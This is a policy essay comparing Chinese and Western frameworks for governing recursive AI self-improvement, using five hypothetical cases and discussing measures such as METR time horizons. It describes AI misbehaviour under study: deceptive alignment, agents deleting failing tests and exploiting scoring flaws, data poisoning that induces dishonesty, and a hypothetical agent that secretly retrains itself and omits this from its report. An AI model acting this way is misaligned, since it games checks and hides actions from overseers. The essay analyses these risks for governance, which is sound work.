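The framework's central idea comes from *Towards AI-45° Law* (2024). The name refers to a diagonal line on a graph of AI capability against safety, along which the two rise together. The paper proposes a "yellow line" as an early warning that a system may be about to cross a red line into extreme danger. Developers would need only basic tests for models below the yellow line, but much stronger evidence of safety for those above it. The paper presents this as an extension of policies such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, so the Chinese framework is partly based on a Western company's thresholds. The yellow line also resembles the early-warning thresholds that the IDAIS scientists had proposed in Venice three months earlier.

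In July 2025, Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI turned the idea into the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, which they offered as an example for developers to adopt. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) explains that a developer whose model approaches a yellow line should add protections and oversight before going further. Crossing a red line can lead to restrictions on the model's further development or release. One red line for biology is "lowering barriers to acquiring and proliferating harmful biological agents", and the framework names sets of test questions for checking how close a model is to that line.

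Despite the name, these red lines work much like Western capability thresholds, describing what a model can do and what its developer should do in response. The consequence of crossing one is less definite than the halt at OpenAI's Critical level. Because the laboratory doesn't run any of the companies, the framework applies only where a developer chooses to use it.

A second edition followed in July 2026. Its red lines cover loss of control as well as cyberattacks, biological and chemical dangers, and large-scale manipulation.

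### What "uncontrolled AI R&D" means in the tests

Shanghai AI Laboratory also tests models against the framework for seven risks, including "uncontrolled AI R&D". *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) reports that no model crossed the yellow line for this risk in the first round. Most models crossed the yellow line for persuasion, and none crossed a red line for any risk. The models of July 2025 were far weaker than today's, so the result is mainly useful as a baseline.

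The second round shows more clearly what the laboratory means by uncontrolled AI R&D. In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested thirteen models available by the end of January 2026. Eight were Chinese, including Zhipu's GLM-4.7 and MiniMax-M2.1, and five were Western, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The laboratory lists three kinds of experiment under uncontrolled AI R&D.

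One tests for deceptive alignment, where a model appears to share its developers' goals during development but secretly pursues different ones. Another tests for what the laboratory calls "misevolution", where an agent picks up bad habits as it adds to its own memory and tools. Suppose a coding agent deletes a test that its program keeps failing, and the system then marks the task as complete. If the agent records this as a successful method, it may delete more tests in future, even without being retrained. An agent could also write a tool with a security hole for one job and then reuse it in later jobs.

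The third experiment followed agents built with OpenClaw, an open-source program, on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. The researchers tested whether agents would become less safe as they absorbed other agents' posts.

Liu and colleagues found that misevolution was a real problem. Agents continued to exploit flaws in how their work was scored and to reuse unsafe tools at rates the researchers considered non-negligible. Reminding them to behave safely gave only superficial protection. Taking part in the Moltbook network, however, did not seem to make the agents less safe.

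An experiment on deception, which the laboratory counts as a separate risk, is relevant to the fear that models will pass their flaws on to their successors. Models became dishonest even in unrelated areas when only 1–5% of the training data was contaminated. If a model wrote 100,000 examples for its successor, 1,000 bad ones might be enough to do damage. The researchers contaminated the data on purpose, so the experiment doesn't show how often a real model would produce such examples or how many a developer's filters would catch. Reducing the share of bad data improved honesty only slightly, which suggests that a developer would have to catch nearly all of it.

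None of the three experiments under uncontrolled AI R&D measures how much of a laboratory's research a model could do or how much it would speed that research up, which are the two quantities OpenAI and Anthropic largely base their thresholds on. A model could pass all the Shanghai tests and still make research five times as fast, while a weak agent could fail them by deleting tests in a student's project. The Shanghai tests check whether AI goes wrong as it changes itself, while the Western thresholds depend on how powerful that process has become. A developer would need to know both, because an AI that introduces a few hidden flaws is much more dangerous if it is also producing a new generation every month.

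Concordia AI monitors models separately and scores their risk in four areas. According to *10 key insights from the frontier ai risk monitoring*, the highest score for loss of control rose by 50% in a year, compared with 38% for biological risks, 31% for cyberattacks and 17% for chemical risks. The GPT and Claude families had consistently low risk scores. The increases are in the highest score that any model has reached so far, which can never fall, and a single high-risk release can raise it even while most models become safer.

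More recent results are still worrying. A May 2026 post listed in Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* describes how safeguards against misuse improved while safety against loss of control stagnated. Another, from August, reports that risk scores rose severalfold and that several models crossed a key threshold.

### What Chinese companies have promised

Three Chinese developers, Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments from the Seoul AI summit in May 2024. Signatories promised to publish a safety framework with thresholds for severe risks, and to stop developing or deploying a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. Each company could choose its own thresholds, so the commitments did not require one for automated AI research.

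In 2025, AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* found that none of the Chinese signatories had fulfilled the commitments, though it also described compliance elsewhere as patchy. That November, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* compared eight developers and listed safety frameworks for Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, but none for DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba Cloud. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) also cites only Western developers for policies on risks such as autonomous AI improvement.

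Seventeen companies, including DeepSeek, Tencent and Zhipu, signed China's own industry commitments in December 2024. AI Frontiers notes that DeepSeek was absent from a second round in 2025. The newer text calls on companies to examine more thoroughly how people might abuse AI in frontier fields. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* interprets this as a possible reference to catastrophic misuse. This promise covers only what people do with AI, so a company could keep it while its model trained a successor without supervision.

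Voluntary promises also cover only a small part of the industry. *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026) cites a Bloomberg Intelligence figure of nearly 1,000 large language models in China. But most are probably too weak to matter for recursive self-improvement, so a promise from the ten strongest developers would cover most of the danger.

Some companies have taken practical steps without publishing thresholds. Concordia AI's newsletter covered a new safety department at ByteDance in October 2026, along with DeepSeek's methods for reducing reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high score without doing what its developers intended. These methods are directly useful for self-improvement, because an AI that cheats on its tests can't reliably judge whether its successor is better.

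### Z.ai's rules for releasing its models

Z.ai came closest to publishing a threshold in November 2026, when it and Concordia AI issued a framework for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) adopts the yellow and red lines from the second edition of the Shanghai framework, including those for loss of control. Under the framework, developers can release green-zone models freely, should restrict or stage the release of yellow-zone models, and should suspend the release of red-zone models and evaluate them again.

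Tse and colleagues argue that developers should be stricter with open-weight models than with closed ones. A company that keeps its model on its own servers can watch for abuse and withdraw the model if something goes wrong. Once people have downloaded a model, the company can do neither, and some users will remove the safeguards. Tse and colleagues therefore recommend that developers judge a model by the worst that a skilled, well-funded group could make of it, and weigh this against how well society could cope.

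However, Tse and colleagues deliberately leave loss of control out of the document's list of risks that open release makes worse. They say there is no substantial evidence that open release worsens this risk, and promise to add it if such evidence appears. This is reasonable for some kinds of loss of control. A model that breaks out of a company's test environment does so before release, so it makes no difference whether the company planned to publish the weights.

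The argument is less convincing for self-improvement. If Z.ai published a model that could train its own successor, anyone with enough computers could start the process without Z.ai's approval, and perhaps without any supervision. Z.ai would not know it was happening and could not stop it. Tse and colleagues make the same points about misuse. They also note that only well-resourced groups can afford to run and modify the largest models, and training a successor would take far more computing. But many companies and governments could still do it, and the cost of reaching a given level of ability tends to fall.

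Another gap in the framework is that its specific instructions for the red zone cover only release, although its general description of the zone also mentions restrictions on development. If Z.ai found that its newest model could do all of Z.ai's AI research, and decided that this put the model in the red zone, the company should suspend the release but might still use the model internally to build the next one. Western companies' thresholds have their own weaknesses, but OpenAI's Critical level applies even to models used only inside the company.

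Z.ai has already released one model in stages. When it introduced GLM-5.3 in August 2026, it cited the risk that people could use the model for harm as well as good. Vetted security partners first tested the model in controlled settings, others then gained access through Z.ai's servers, and the company published the full weights only after it had finished its safety evaluations. A month earlier, Tang had argued in an internal memo that real safety comes from broad participation, sharing and oversight rather than from technological barriers (Popa, 2026, *Zhipu's founder makes the case for open frontier AI*). The staged release is compatible with that argument, since the weights did become public, but the company evidently accepted delaying their publication to check the model's safety.

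### Do developers pursue what officials warn of?

TC260 warned in September 2026 that AI was already improving itself recursively, and within weeks Tang described the same process as a critical path to general intelligence. Zheng Nanning, an expert who had briefed the Politburo on AI in April 2025, warned at the World AI Conference that July that recursive self-improvement could lead to loss of control, according to Concordia AI.

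China's policy, so far as it has one, is to pursue self-improving AI and try to keep it under control, so it would be misleading to say that these companies are defying their government. TC260 asks for vigilance but calls innovation the first priority in the same document, and no official text contains an instruction to stop. Luo announced the arrival of self-evolution at a state-backed event. Enthusiasm and worry also overlap among companies and officials. Tang sees risks to human oversight in the path he recommends, and a state-backed laboratory has contributed both to the roadmap for self-improvement and to the tests for when it goes wrong.

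Western developers have much the same policy. In June 2026, Anthropic said it was getting closer to recursive self-improvement and called for the option of a temporary global pause. Chow reports that some critics dismissed this combination as marketing. OpenAI plans to build an automated AI researcher and has written a rule for halting development if the system becomes too capable.

The clearest difference is that leading Western developers have tied their warnings to their own conduct. Anthropic had to say publicly whether it had reached its threshold, and OpenAI paused some of its training when a model reached the Critical level for hacking. These commitments are weak in many ways, but outsiders can criticise a company for breaking or rewriting them. In China, the most prominent warnings about self-improvement come from scientists, a standards committee and a Party journal. Zhipu has not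 set a threshold, so it would not have to announce reaching one if it succeeded in building a fully self-training model.

Chinese developers also publish the weights of many of their strongest models, while Anthropic, OpenAI and Google keep theirs on their own servers. A company that decides its model has become too good at AI research can restrict who uses it if the weights are still private, but once they are published, the company can only warn people and hold back the next model.

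Chow describes American companies as hoping that self-improvement will widen their lead, and Chinese companies as trying to close the gap. A developer that is behind is less likely to be the first to lose control of a self-improving system, which may be one reason the danger seems less urgent to it. It also has a strong reason to try self-improvement, since a company with fewer chips than its rivals gains a great deal from an AI that finds ways to train the next one with less computing power.

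## Would the texts forbid the same acts?

The texts would not all forbid the same acts, because only the IDAIS clause forbids anything outright. They could still cover the same acts in different ways, and five cases show how far they do. The texts are closest on a model that builds its own successor and further apart on an agent that changes itself unprompted, although hardly anyone would defend that.

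### Five cases and four possible answers

Each case takes place at a leading laboratory with one of the best models of 2026. The IDAIS column uses the middle reading of the clause, which requires people to approve each new generation of model, do a real part of the work and hold controls that the model cannot bypass. The company columns cover only the thresholds for AI research. The OpenAI column uses the April 2025 edition of the company's safety rules, which OpenAI was rewriting by August 2026, as Constantin reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026). The Google DeepMind column uses the third edition of the Frontier Safety Framework, which Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) introduced in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*.

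"Not covered" includes acts that a text allows. A question mark means the entry depends on how someone reads the wording, or on facts the case does not specify.

| Case | IDAIS clause | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | Framework 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. AI writes most of the code and people review it | Not covered | Triggers safeguards? | Triggers safeguards? | Triggers safeguards? | Named as a risk? |
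| 2. People approve a programme once, and agents choose and run the experiments | Not covered? | Triggers safeguards | Triggers safeguards? | Triggers safeguards? | Named as a risk |
| 3. A model trains a stronger successor from start to finish, and a person signs off its release | Forbidden? | Triggers safeguards? | Triggers safeguards? | Triggers safeguards? | Named as a risk |
| 4. An agent changes its own weights or tools unprompted | Forbidden? | Not covered? | Not covered? | Not covered? | Named as a risk |
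| 5. A model claims to be self-aware and changes nothing | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Named as a risk? |

### Case 1: people review the code

This is the easiest case under the IDAIS clause, since reviewers who read the code give both approval and assistance. It is also close to how large companies work now. *递归自我改进* (Wang Lingyi, 2026), a survey of self-improvement research published on the Chinese business site Huxiu, reports that AI writes more than 75% of Google's production code, but only 11.9% of code changes involve very little human interaction.

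The Western thresholds don't depend on whether anyone reviews the code. OpenAI's High level depends on whether the model helps as much as a good mid-career research engineer would. Such an engineer also does work besides writing code, such as finding out why a training run failed, but models do some of that too. According to *当AI开始自己造自己* (2026), a commentary in the Chinese business newspaper Economic Observer, OpenAI said in February that early versions of GPT-5.3-Codex had helped monitor and debug the model's own training. A model that does this and also writes most of the code probably reaches High.

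Anthropic's threshold depends on whether progress has doubled, and the amount of code is a poor guide to that. Anthropic wrote in June that its engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025, but two months later it estimated that the pace of progress had still less than doubled. However, help with coding can be enough to double the pace. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) cites METR's estimate that Anthropic's benchmark scores rose as much in the past year as they previously would have in two. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance, with substantial uncertainty. A laboratory could therefore cross Anthropic's threshold while people still read every line of code. It might also reach Google's acceleration level, which requires "substantially" faster progress but gives no number.

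Framework 3.0 probably also covers a laboratory where AI writes most of the code. TC260 wrote that AI was already improving itself recursively, so it must have been counting partial loops like this one.

### Case 2: one approval for a whole programme

OpenAI has come close to case 2. *The AI doomsday fear hidden in self-improving AI* (Scribner, 2026) reports that, according to an employee, the company had largely automated the training of new experimental models, with AI systems running experiments under human direction. In case 2, the agents also decide which experiments to run.

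The programme falls outside the IDAIS clause, even though one signature covers a month of work that nobody looks at. The clause applies when a system copies itself, improves itself or creates another of similar ability. Most of the experiments do none of these. They train small models, far weaker than the agents that built them, to find out whether an idea works. The clause would apply once someone put the results into a new frontier model, and that normally takes another decision.

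It could come under the prohibition in two ways. The original approval might also cover training the next model, which turns case 2 into case 3. Or the agents might start using their own discoveries. According to Wang Lingyi, AIDE², the research agent that rewrites itself, found seven improvements in eight days of running on its own. A manager who approves 500 experiments on 1 March could find by the 10th that the agents have rewritten the program that plans the experiments. The agents would then have improved themselves with only very general approval and no human help.

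A model that can choose and run experiments does at least as much as the hypothetical assistant OpenAI describes, so that entry is probably correct. The entries for Anthropic and Google still depend on how fast research goes. Agents that work overnight would usually speed it up, but not if they waste most of their experiments.

This case is clearer than the first under Framework 3.0, because the optimisation is autonomous. TC260 also has a separate entry on agents that misread people's intentions or drift from the planned path, and both could happen in a programme that people approved once and then left alone.

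### Case 3: a successor from start to finish

On the middle reading, the IDAIS clause forbids case 3. The clause requires human approval for creating the successor, but in this case a person approves only the release, when the successor already exists. People didn't help with the research either. The answer has a question mark because someone could argue that the company approved the work by giving the model access to the data centre, and assisted by paying for the electricity.

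OpenAI's framework also makes the signature largely irrelevant, since the Critical level applies during development, "irrespective of deployment plans". The two texts agree on this. There is also a practical reason to check earlier. As Lermen notes in *The Term Recursive Self-Improvement Is Often Used Incorrectly*, a new generation might learn to cheat in training environments that a less capable generation designed. The person signing at the end would then see excellent scores and have little reason to refuse.

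OpenAI's entry isn't "forbidden", because the halt at Critical lasts only until the company has specified adequate safeguards. Judging by Astra, specifying them might take a few weeks.

OpenAI's two criteria for the Critical level, a superhuman research agent or a fivefold speed-up, also miss some fully automated research. A model that built its successor alone, but was no better or faster than an ordinary research team, would meet neither. It would still be rated High, so OpenAI would have to improve security but not halt development.

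Anthropic's threshold has a similar gap because AI could fully automate research without doubling its pace. Google's cost condition could keep the model below the automation level. These exceptions may not last long, because an AI that can do all the research is likely to become faster and cheaper within a generation or two.

### Case 4: an agent that changes itself

An agent that retrains itself without permission is the clearest breach of the IDAIS clause, provided that the change makes it better. Wang Lingyi describes an experiment called Self-Rewriting, in which a model with 27 billion parameters edited its own weights. It gained 6.6 percentage points on mathematics problems it had not seen before and kept improving for eight rounds. Smaller models gained nothing or made themselves worse. The researchers set up the experiment, so it is not an example of case 4. But if a small agent tried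 the same thing unprompted and made itself worse, it would not have broken the rule as literally worded, though a regulator would surely want to cover the attempt.

Tools are harder to classify than weights, because an agent's tools could be seen as separate from "itself". Another system, ELITE, raised a model's score on SWE-bench Pro, a test of realistic programming tasks, from 60.0% to 85.6% by changing the software around the model without changing the model itself. If tools don't count, an agent could make a gain of that size without improving "itself". But if they do count, the clause also forbids an office assistant from writing itself a shortcut for renaming files. The word "significantly", which the Global Call added, would help separate these cases.

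An "unprompted" act isn't always "unapproved", either. If a company has told its agent that it can write any tools it needs, that is a kind of explicit approval, even for a tool nobody specifically requested.

The three companies' thresholds barely apply to this case. OpenAI's category concerns a model's ability to accelerate research, including by raising its own capability, whether or not it has permission. OpenAI studies self-copying but doesn't yet track it, and its entry on that risk covers a model that copies itself "whether when explicitly instructed, or at its own initiative". The IDAIS clause, by contrast, depends entirely on that distinction.

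Other parts of OpenAI's framework come closer to covering case 4. One entry concerns models that undermine their safeguards, for instance by deceiving overseers. If a model is already rated High or Critical in a tracked category, OpenAI must show that the safeguards would withstand such behaviour. So OpenAI would probably respond to case 4 at the frontier, but under a different heading and only because the model was dangerous for another reason.

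The closest match is TC260's entry on unexpected behaviour, which covers a model that takes system permissions without authorisation. An agent would normally need such permissions to overwrite its own weights. The committee adds that such behaviour casts doubt on whether people can still interrupt a model and trust its test results. The legal scholar Wen Yuheng told CCTV News that the third edition puts more emphasis on agents because their actions in a virtual space can now affect the physical world.

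### Case 5: a claim to be self-aware

In this case, a model only produces a sentence. The IDAIS clause doesn't apply, since the model neither copies nor improves itself. The Western thresholds don't apply either. OpenAI's criteria help explain why those thresholds leave out self-awareness. OpenAI tracks a capability only if, among other things, it has a plausible path to severe harm and can be measured. Self-awareness would fail the measurement requirement, which is enough to exclude it.

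The entry for Framework 3.0 is the oddest in the table. If the claim of consciousness is true, it describes a danger that TC260 listed in the framework's first two editions, although the committee was most plausibly thinking of AI with a will of its own. If the claim is false, it technically fits the third edition's entry on "hallucination", which covers outputs that don't correspond to reality. TC260 also warns that human-like design can mislead people about what a robot is and make them emotionally dependent on it.

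Case 5 also shows that a chatbot's claims to be conscious are a separate concern from its ability to build a better model. A company could reasonably want to stop its chatbot from making such claims to lonely users, whether or not it has that ability. Only the Chinese texts list self-awareness among the dangers of AI escaping control, but they wouldn't forbid anything here that the Western texts allow.

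### Permission and speed

The largest difference in the table is between the IDAIS clause, which is about permission, and the company thresholds, which are mostly about AI capability and the speed of research. To illustrate how much these can differ, suppose OpenAI and Anthropic both had a baseline of twenty weeks per model generation, although their actual baselines differ. Progress would be twice as fast when a generation takes ten weeks, and would reach OpenAI's fivefold speed-up when a generation takes four.

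A laboratory where people choose the experiments, read every change, and use AI to finish a generation in nine weeks would comply with the IDAIS clause but cross Anthropic's threshold. A second laboratory, where the current model secretly builds the next one in twelve weeks and is about as good at research as the people it replaces, would severely violate the clause. But its pace would be only 1.7 times the old one, so it would stay below Anthropic's threshold and OpenAI's Critical level. It would reach only OpenAI's High level, which requires better security.

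Each approach has a gap that the other would cover. Requiring permission does little if research moves too fast for the people giving it to keep up, and measuring the speed of research doesn't help when a slow process is hidden from view.

### Who has to obey?

The texts also differ in whose conduct they cover. In case 4 a system acts, perhaps against its developer's wishes, whereas in case 3 the company may have planned everything. The IDAIS clause, which begins "No AI system should", is worded as a rule for the system, but an AI system can't be fined, so somebody has to turn the clause into duties for people.

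AGORA, a database of AI governance documents, classes the IDAIS statement as applying mainly to governments and TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* (2024) as applying mainly to the private sector. The Western frameworks apply to the companies that wrote them. If an agent rewrote itself, a reader of the IDAIS statement would ask why the government had let anyone build a system that could do so. TC260 would be more likely to ask why the developer gave the agent so many permissions. OpenAI's safety committee, following the company's framework, would ask how capable the model is.

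A good system of rules would include all of these questions, but they lead to different prohibitions. For example, a rule about what systems do might still allow a company to automate everything on purpose, and one about company policy might not cover a model that escapes despite a good policy.

### Do the texts overlap on case 4?

The texts are most likely to overlap in forbidding a very capable system from changing itself, or building its replacement, after people have lost control of the process. Case 4 is a good test because it can happen with almost any model.

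Suppose an agent running on a laboratory's best model discovers that it can write to the folder that holds its own weights. It retrains itself overnight to design better experiments and leaves this out of its morning report. All the texts apply to this case in some way. The IDAIS clause forbids it, and TC260's entry on unexpected behaviour describes it well. The companies will probably have reached a threshold already, because the model is so good at research.

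The overlap disappears if a student's small model does the same thing on a laptop, because the model is nowhere near any company's threshold.

Even in the laboratory, the texts overlap less than they appear to. The model's skill or the pace of research triggers the companies' duties under their research thresholds, so those duties would be the same if the agent had not changed its weights. The overnight retraining is at most evidence of that skill. The texts can therefore all apply to the same agent, but for different reasons.

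### The company that authorises everything

Case 3 can go wrong in the opposite way. Suppose a laboratory's chief executive signs an order for the current model to train a stronger successor. The order gives the model a whole data centre, a goal and a list of safety tests that the successor must pass. Staff keep the computers running but do none of the research. Six weeks later the chief executive reads the results and approves the release.

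This version is much better for the company than case 3 in the table, because the approval is explicit and comes first. The company now complies with the IDAIS clause if and only if setting the goal, writing the tests and supplying the computers count as "assistance". On the middle reading they don't, so the company doesn't comply.

The Western thresholds do not depend on any of this. If the model is better than human scientists, it is Critical under OpenAI's framework, and OpenAI would have to halt even if everyone responsible had agreed to continue. A generation that used to take twenty weeks now takes six, so progress is more than three times as fast, and a laboratory that sustained this pace would cross Anthropic's threshold. Google's automation level would apply if the costs were comparable.

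The authorised successor can therefore satisfy the clause and still cross the thresholds, while the student's agent breaks the clause without crossing any of them. Neither kind of rule covers everything the other does, so a government couldn't adopt whichever text seemed stricter and assume that it had covered the rest.

### The argument for a shared core

The best argument for a shared core is that every text is meant to keep people in control of what AI becomes, and the texts differ in how they try to do so. On this view, requiring permission protects that control directly. Rapid improvement is a warning that people may be losing control, because they need time to read, test and refuse changes.

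OpenAI's framework supports this reading. Its stated reason for the Critical level is that research could accelerate until OpenAI's oversight can no longer identify new risks, "including risks to maintaining human control of the AI system itself". OpenAI's goal of keeping people in the self-improvement loop is also fairly close to the IDAIS demand for human assistance, although IDAIS makes that assistance a condition, which is much stronger than a goal.

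In the preface to Framework 3.0, TC260 worries about the technology's "speed and direction" (速度与方向). The phrase combines the concern behind the Western thresholds, which is largely speed, with the concern in the IDAIS clause, which is who decides the direction. Shared vocabulary doesn't prove much, but TC260's wording is more specific than the usual call for safe AI.

The Economic Observer commentary, which isn't official policy, criticises OpenAI's and Anthropic's proposals because they would regulate according to capability and catastrophic risk without breaking up the self-improvement loop itself. It proposes five tiers, from ordinary research assistance, with no extra limits, to full recursive self-improvement, where unsupervised development would be banned in principle. People would have to approve every major change before deployment. The tiers resemble the graded levels used in the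 West, and the approval requirement resembles the one in the IDAIS clause. The commentary therefore shows that the two approaches are compatible and that combining them makes sense to a Chinese author.

The authorised successor is less of a problem on this view. If people set the goal but could no longer understand or correct what the model was doing, their permission wouldn't amount to control. The same objection would then apply under a sensible reading of either the IDAIS clause or OpenAI's framework.

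### The argument that the agreement is verbal

Two towns can both fear dog bites and require dogs to be "under control", yet have different laws. If one town means that the dog must be on a lead and the other means that it must come when called, an obedient dog walking without a lead breaks the law only in the first town.

"Human control" may be a phrase like this. The IDAIS clause requires people to consent and take part. When Anthropic reached the threshold, it did more safety work and continued its research. In Framework 3.0, control means something closer to the ability to monitor and stop AI. The chief executive's fully automated laboratory might therefore count as under control there, although the middle reading of the IDAIS clause forbids it.

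Despite their agreement, the two sides may also see the danger differently. According to Channel NewsAsia (2026), debate in the United States focuses on whether frontier AI could threaten humanity, while Chinese policymakers largely see AI as powerful but governable. If AI is governable, losing control is an engineering and management problem, and the natural response is to improve monitoring while continuing the research, whereas doubt about whether it can be governed is a reason to refrain from some kinds of research. Both sides could therefore sign a sentence about keeping AI under human control and still disagree about whether to start an automated training run.

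This contrast has limits, since Qing Yuan's article in Qiushi warned about human survival two months later and the Western companies are carrying on too. The companies' behaviour strengthens the argument, because it shows that the words need not restrain either side. The texts also can't be treated as promises by China and the West. The scientists who wrote the IDAIS clause signed as individuals, and the Carnegie Endowment describes even the second edition of TC260's framework as showing how "technical experts and policy advisers" understand the risks.

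The verbal argument better describes what the texts forbid today. Only one column of the table contains "forbidden", and those entries depend on two undefined words, "itself" and "assistance". The argument for a shared core better explains why people wrote the texts. That is useful to a drafter, because people who share a reason for a rule can sometimes agree on its wording later. Since the first edition, TC260 has listed promoting consensus among governments, companies and international organisations as one of its aims.

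### Where a common line could run

A shared red line depends partly on whether anyone can separate ordinary AI development from the kind that needs a special rule. The Institute for Security and Technology (IST) began a project on this question in August 2026 with the Future of Life Institute and a grant of $875,000 (*IST Launches Initiative for Managing the Risks from Recursive Self-Improvement (RSI)*, 2026). IST wants to identify thresholds that people can act on and work out who should step in when a system starts to modify its own behaviour. Its page on the *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative* describes broad agreement that such systems need a new kind of oversight, but "no consensus on what that should look like".

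In *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, Jackson asks how to distinguish routine AI development from true recursive self-improvement. Case 1 is clearly routine, but people disagree about what counts as recursive self-improvement. Anthropic's definition matches case 3, where an AI designs and develops its own successor. Lermen reserves the term for a system that modifies itself directly, understands its own workings and gets fast feedback. That is closer to case 4, and it excludes a model that studies its successor as a black box. Wang Lingyi requires that an improvement last into the next round, so a model that thinks for longer about one question has not improved itself. A treaty that banned "true" recursive self-improvement without choosing between these definitions would let each side use the one that exempted its own laboratories.

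Jackson also asks which "configurations" call for stronger safeguards, which is a more promising question for a common line. The same model can be used as a coding assistant or to train its own successor. The two configurations differ in who can start a large training run, who judges the result and whether the model can alter either arrangement. The Economic Observer commentary similarly proposes that no single system should control every stage of the loop.

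A common line might then forbid a model above an agreed level of research ability from starting to train a successor or making a lasting change to itself without permission from people who could test the result independently. The ability threshold would come from the Western approach, and the restricted acts from the IDAIS clause. TC260's concern with agents' permissions would help to enforce the line.

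This line would allow cases 1 and 5. It would forbid case 3 as described in the table, because nobody agreed to the training before it began. The chief executive's order would satisfy it only if the laboratory still had people who could check the successor without relying on the model that built it. In case 4 it would stop the laboratory's agent but not the student, which is a better result than any existing text gives.

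Case 2 would remain difficult. The agents could experiment freely until the results went into a new model, and the line depends on there being a clear moment when this happens. But a laboratory that improved its model slightly every night would never reach a point where a new model began. In a few months it could make what used to be a whole generation of progress, with each night's change too small for anyone to think it needed permission.

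## How would anyone know that the line had been crossed?

If a laboratory improved its model a little every night, no single event would mark the start of a new generation, so people would have to recognise the danger from measurements. They could look at the length of the tasks AI can do, the share of the research it does, the speed of progress, and whether each gain leads to a larger one. Task length is the easiest to measure. The last matters most for recursive self-improvement, but nobody can measure it yet.

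### The length of tasks

METR measures a model's "time horizon", which is the length of task that the model completes half the time. A task's length is the time it takes a skilled person. METR gives the model a large set of tasks that people have also done and finds the length at which its success rate falls to 50%. If a model completes nearly all the ten-minute tasks, half the four-hour ones and hardly any that take a week, its horizon is about four hours, even if it works much faster than a person.

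In METR's latest results, published on 20 November as *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that time horizons on largely software-based tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. On a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers, public models now reach up to 27 hours.

The main limitation of time horizons is that they are measured on tasks with checkable answers, which much of research lacks. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. An AI could therefore have a very long time horizon and still be poor at deciding what to study.

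Work inside companies is also messier than a test. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the time horizons that forecasters extrapolate from METR's chart with data that OpenAI and Google have published about their own use of AI. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's. Part of the gap may come from errors in converting a general capability score into a time horizon. Even so, the gap is a good reason not to assume that a model with a 27-hour horizon on METR's tasks can handle 27 hours of work on any research project.

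A doubling of the task length AI can handle does not always represent the same gain in ability. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results for 26 AIs on 228 tasks and found that tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rises fairly steadily with each doubling of task length, so recent doublings are easier to compare with one another.

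### The share of research that AI does

In June 2026 Anthropic argued that measuring how much AI speeds up AI development takes direct evidence from inside the companies, and that public benchmarks cannot show it. 53AI reposted the account in Chinese and English. Anthropic's evidence was largely about code. The eightfold increase in its engineers' code output began in 2025, when Claude started to run code instead of only suggesting it, and steepened in 2026 as models worked alone for longer. Anthropic warned that eightfold was "almost certainly an overstatement" of the real productivity gain, because lines of code measure quantity rather than quality.

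Even eight times as much good code would not make research eight times as fast. Suppose a project's time is split equally between coding and waiting for experiments. If AI makes only the coding eight times as fast, the project takes $0.5 + 0.5/8 \approx 0.56$ of its old time, making it about 1.8 times as fast. Likewise, if people still do a tenth of the original work at their old speed, research can't become more than ten times as fast, however fast the AI is. Automating that last tenth could then speed up research more than all the earlier automation did, although AI's share of the work would rise only from 90% to 100%.

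Staff surveys could cover more of the work than code counts do, but people are poor judges of how much AI helps them. Anthropic used such a survey in its February Risk Report, where it argued that the danger from automated research was very low. METR (2026) reviewed the survey and thought it provided little evidence about the danger, because the sample was too small, the questions were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked how much research could accelerate before AI fully automates it. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but based that conclusion on its own tests and other evidence.

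In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic has since proposed regularly measuring how much of the research AI performs, how well people oversee the company's AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. The oversight measure is closest to the IDAIS clause, because increases in task length, speed and the share of work done by AI don't show whether anyone approved what the AI was doing.

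### The speed of progress

A company could skip these intermediate steps and ask whether its models are improving faster than before. METR did this in its October assessment of Anthropic, using data on training and computing, benchmark scores for unreleased models, forecasts for a future model, and interviews with staff. It found that models were improving roughly twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with an uncertainty range of about 1.3 to 3 times, according to the summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). METR also saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration.

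Faster progress doesn't show that AI caused it, though. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its index of many benchmarks began rising 90% faster in April 2024, roughly when companies began to focus on reinforcement learning and on models that reason before they answer. A new training method can nearly double the pace, even if people invented it and did most of the work. Anthropic's threshold therefore also requires that the acceleration be plausibly due to AI automating research, as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in its assessment and saw only the public version, concluded in early November that Anthropic had already crossed that threshold. Anthropic had just told investors that it "may imminently meet" it.

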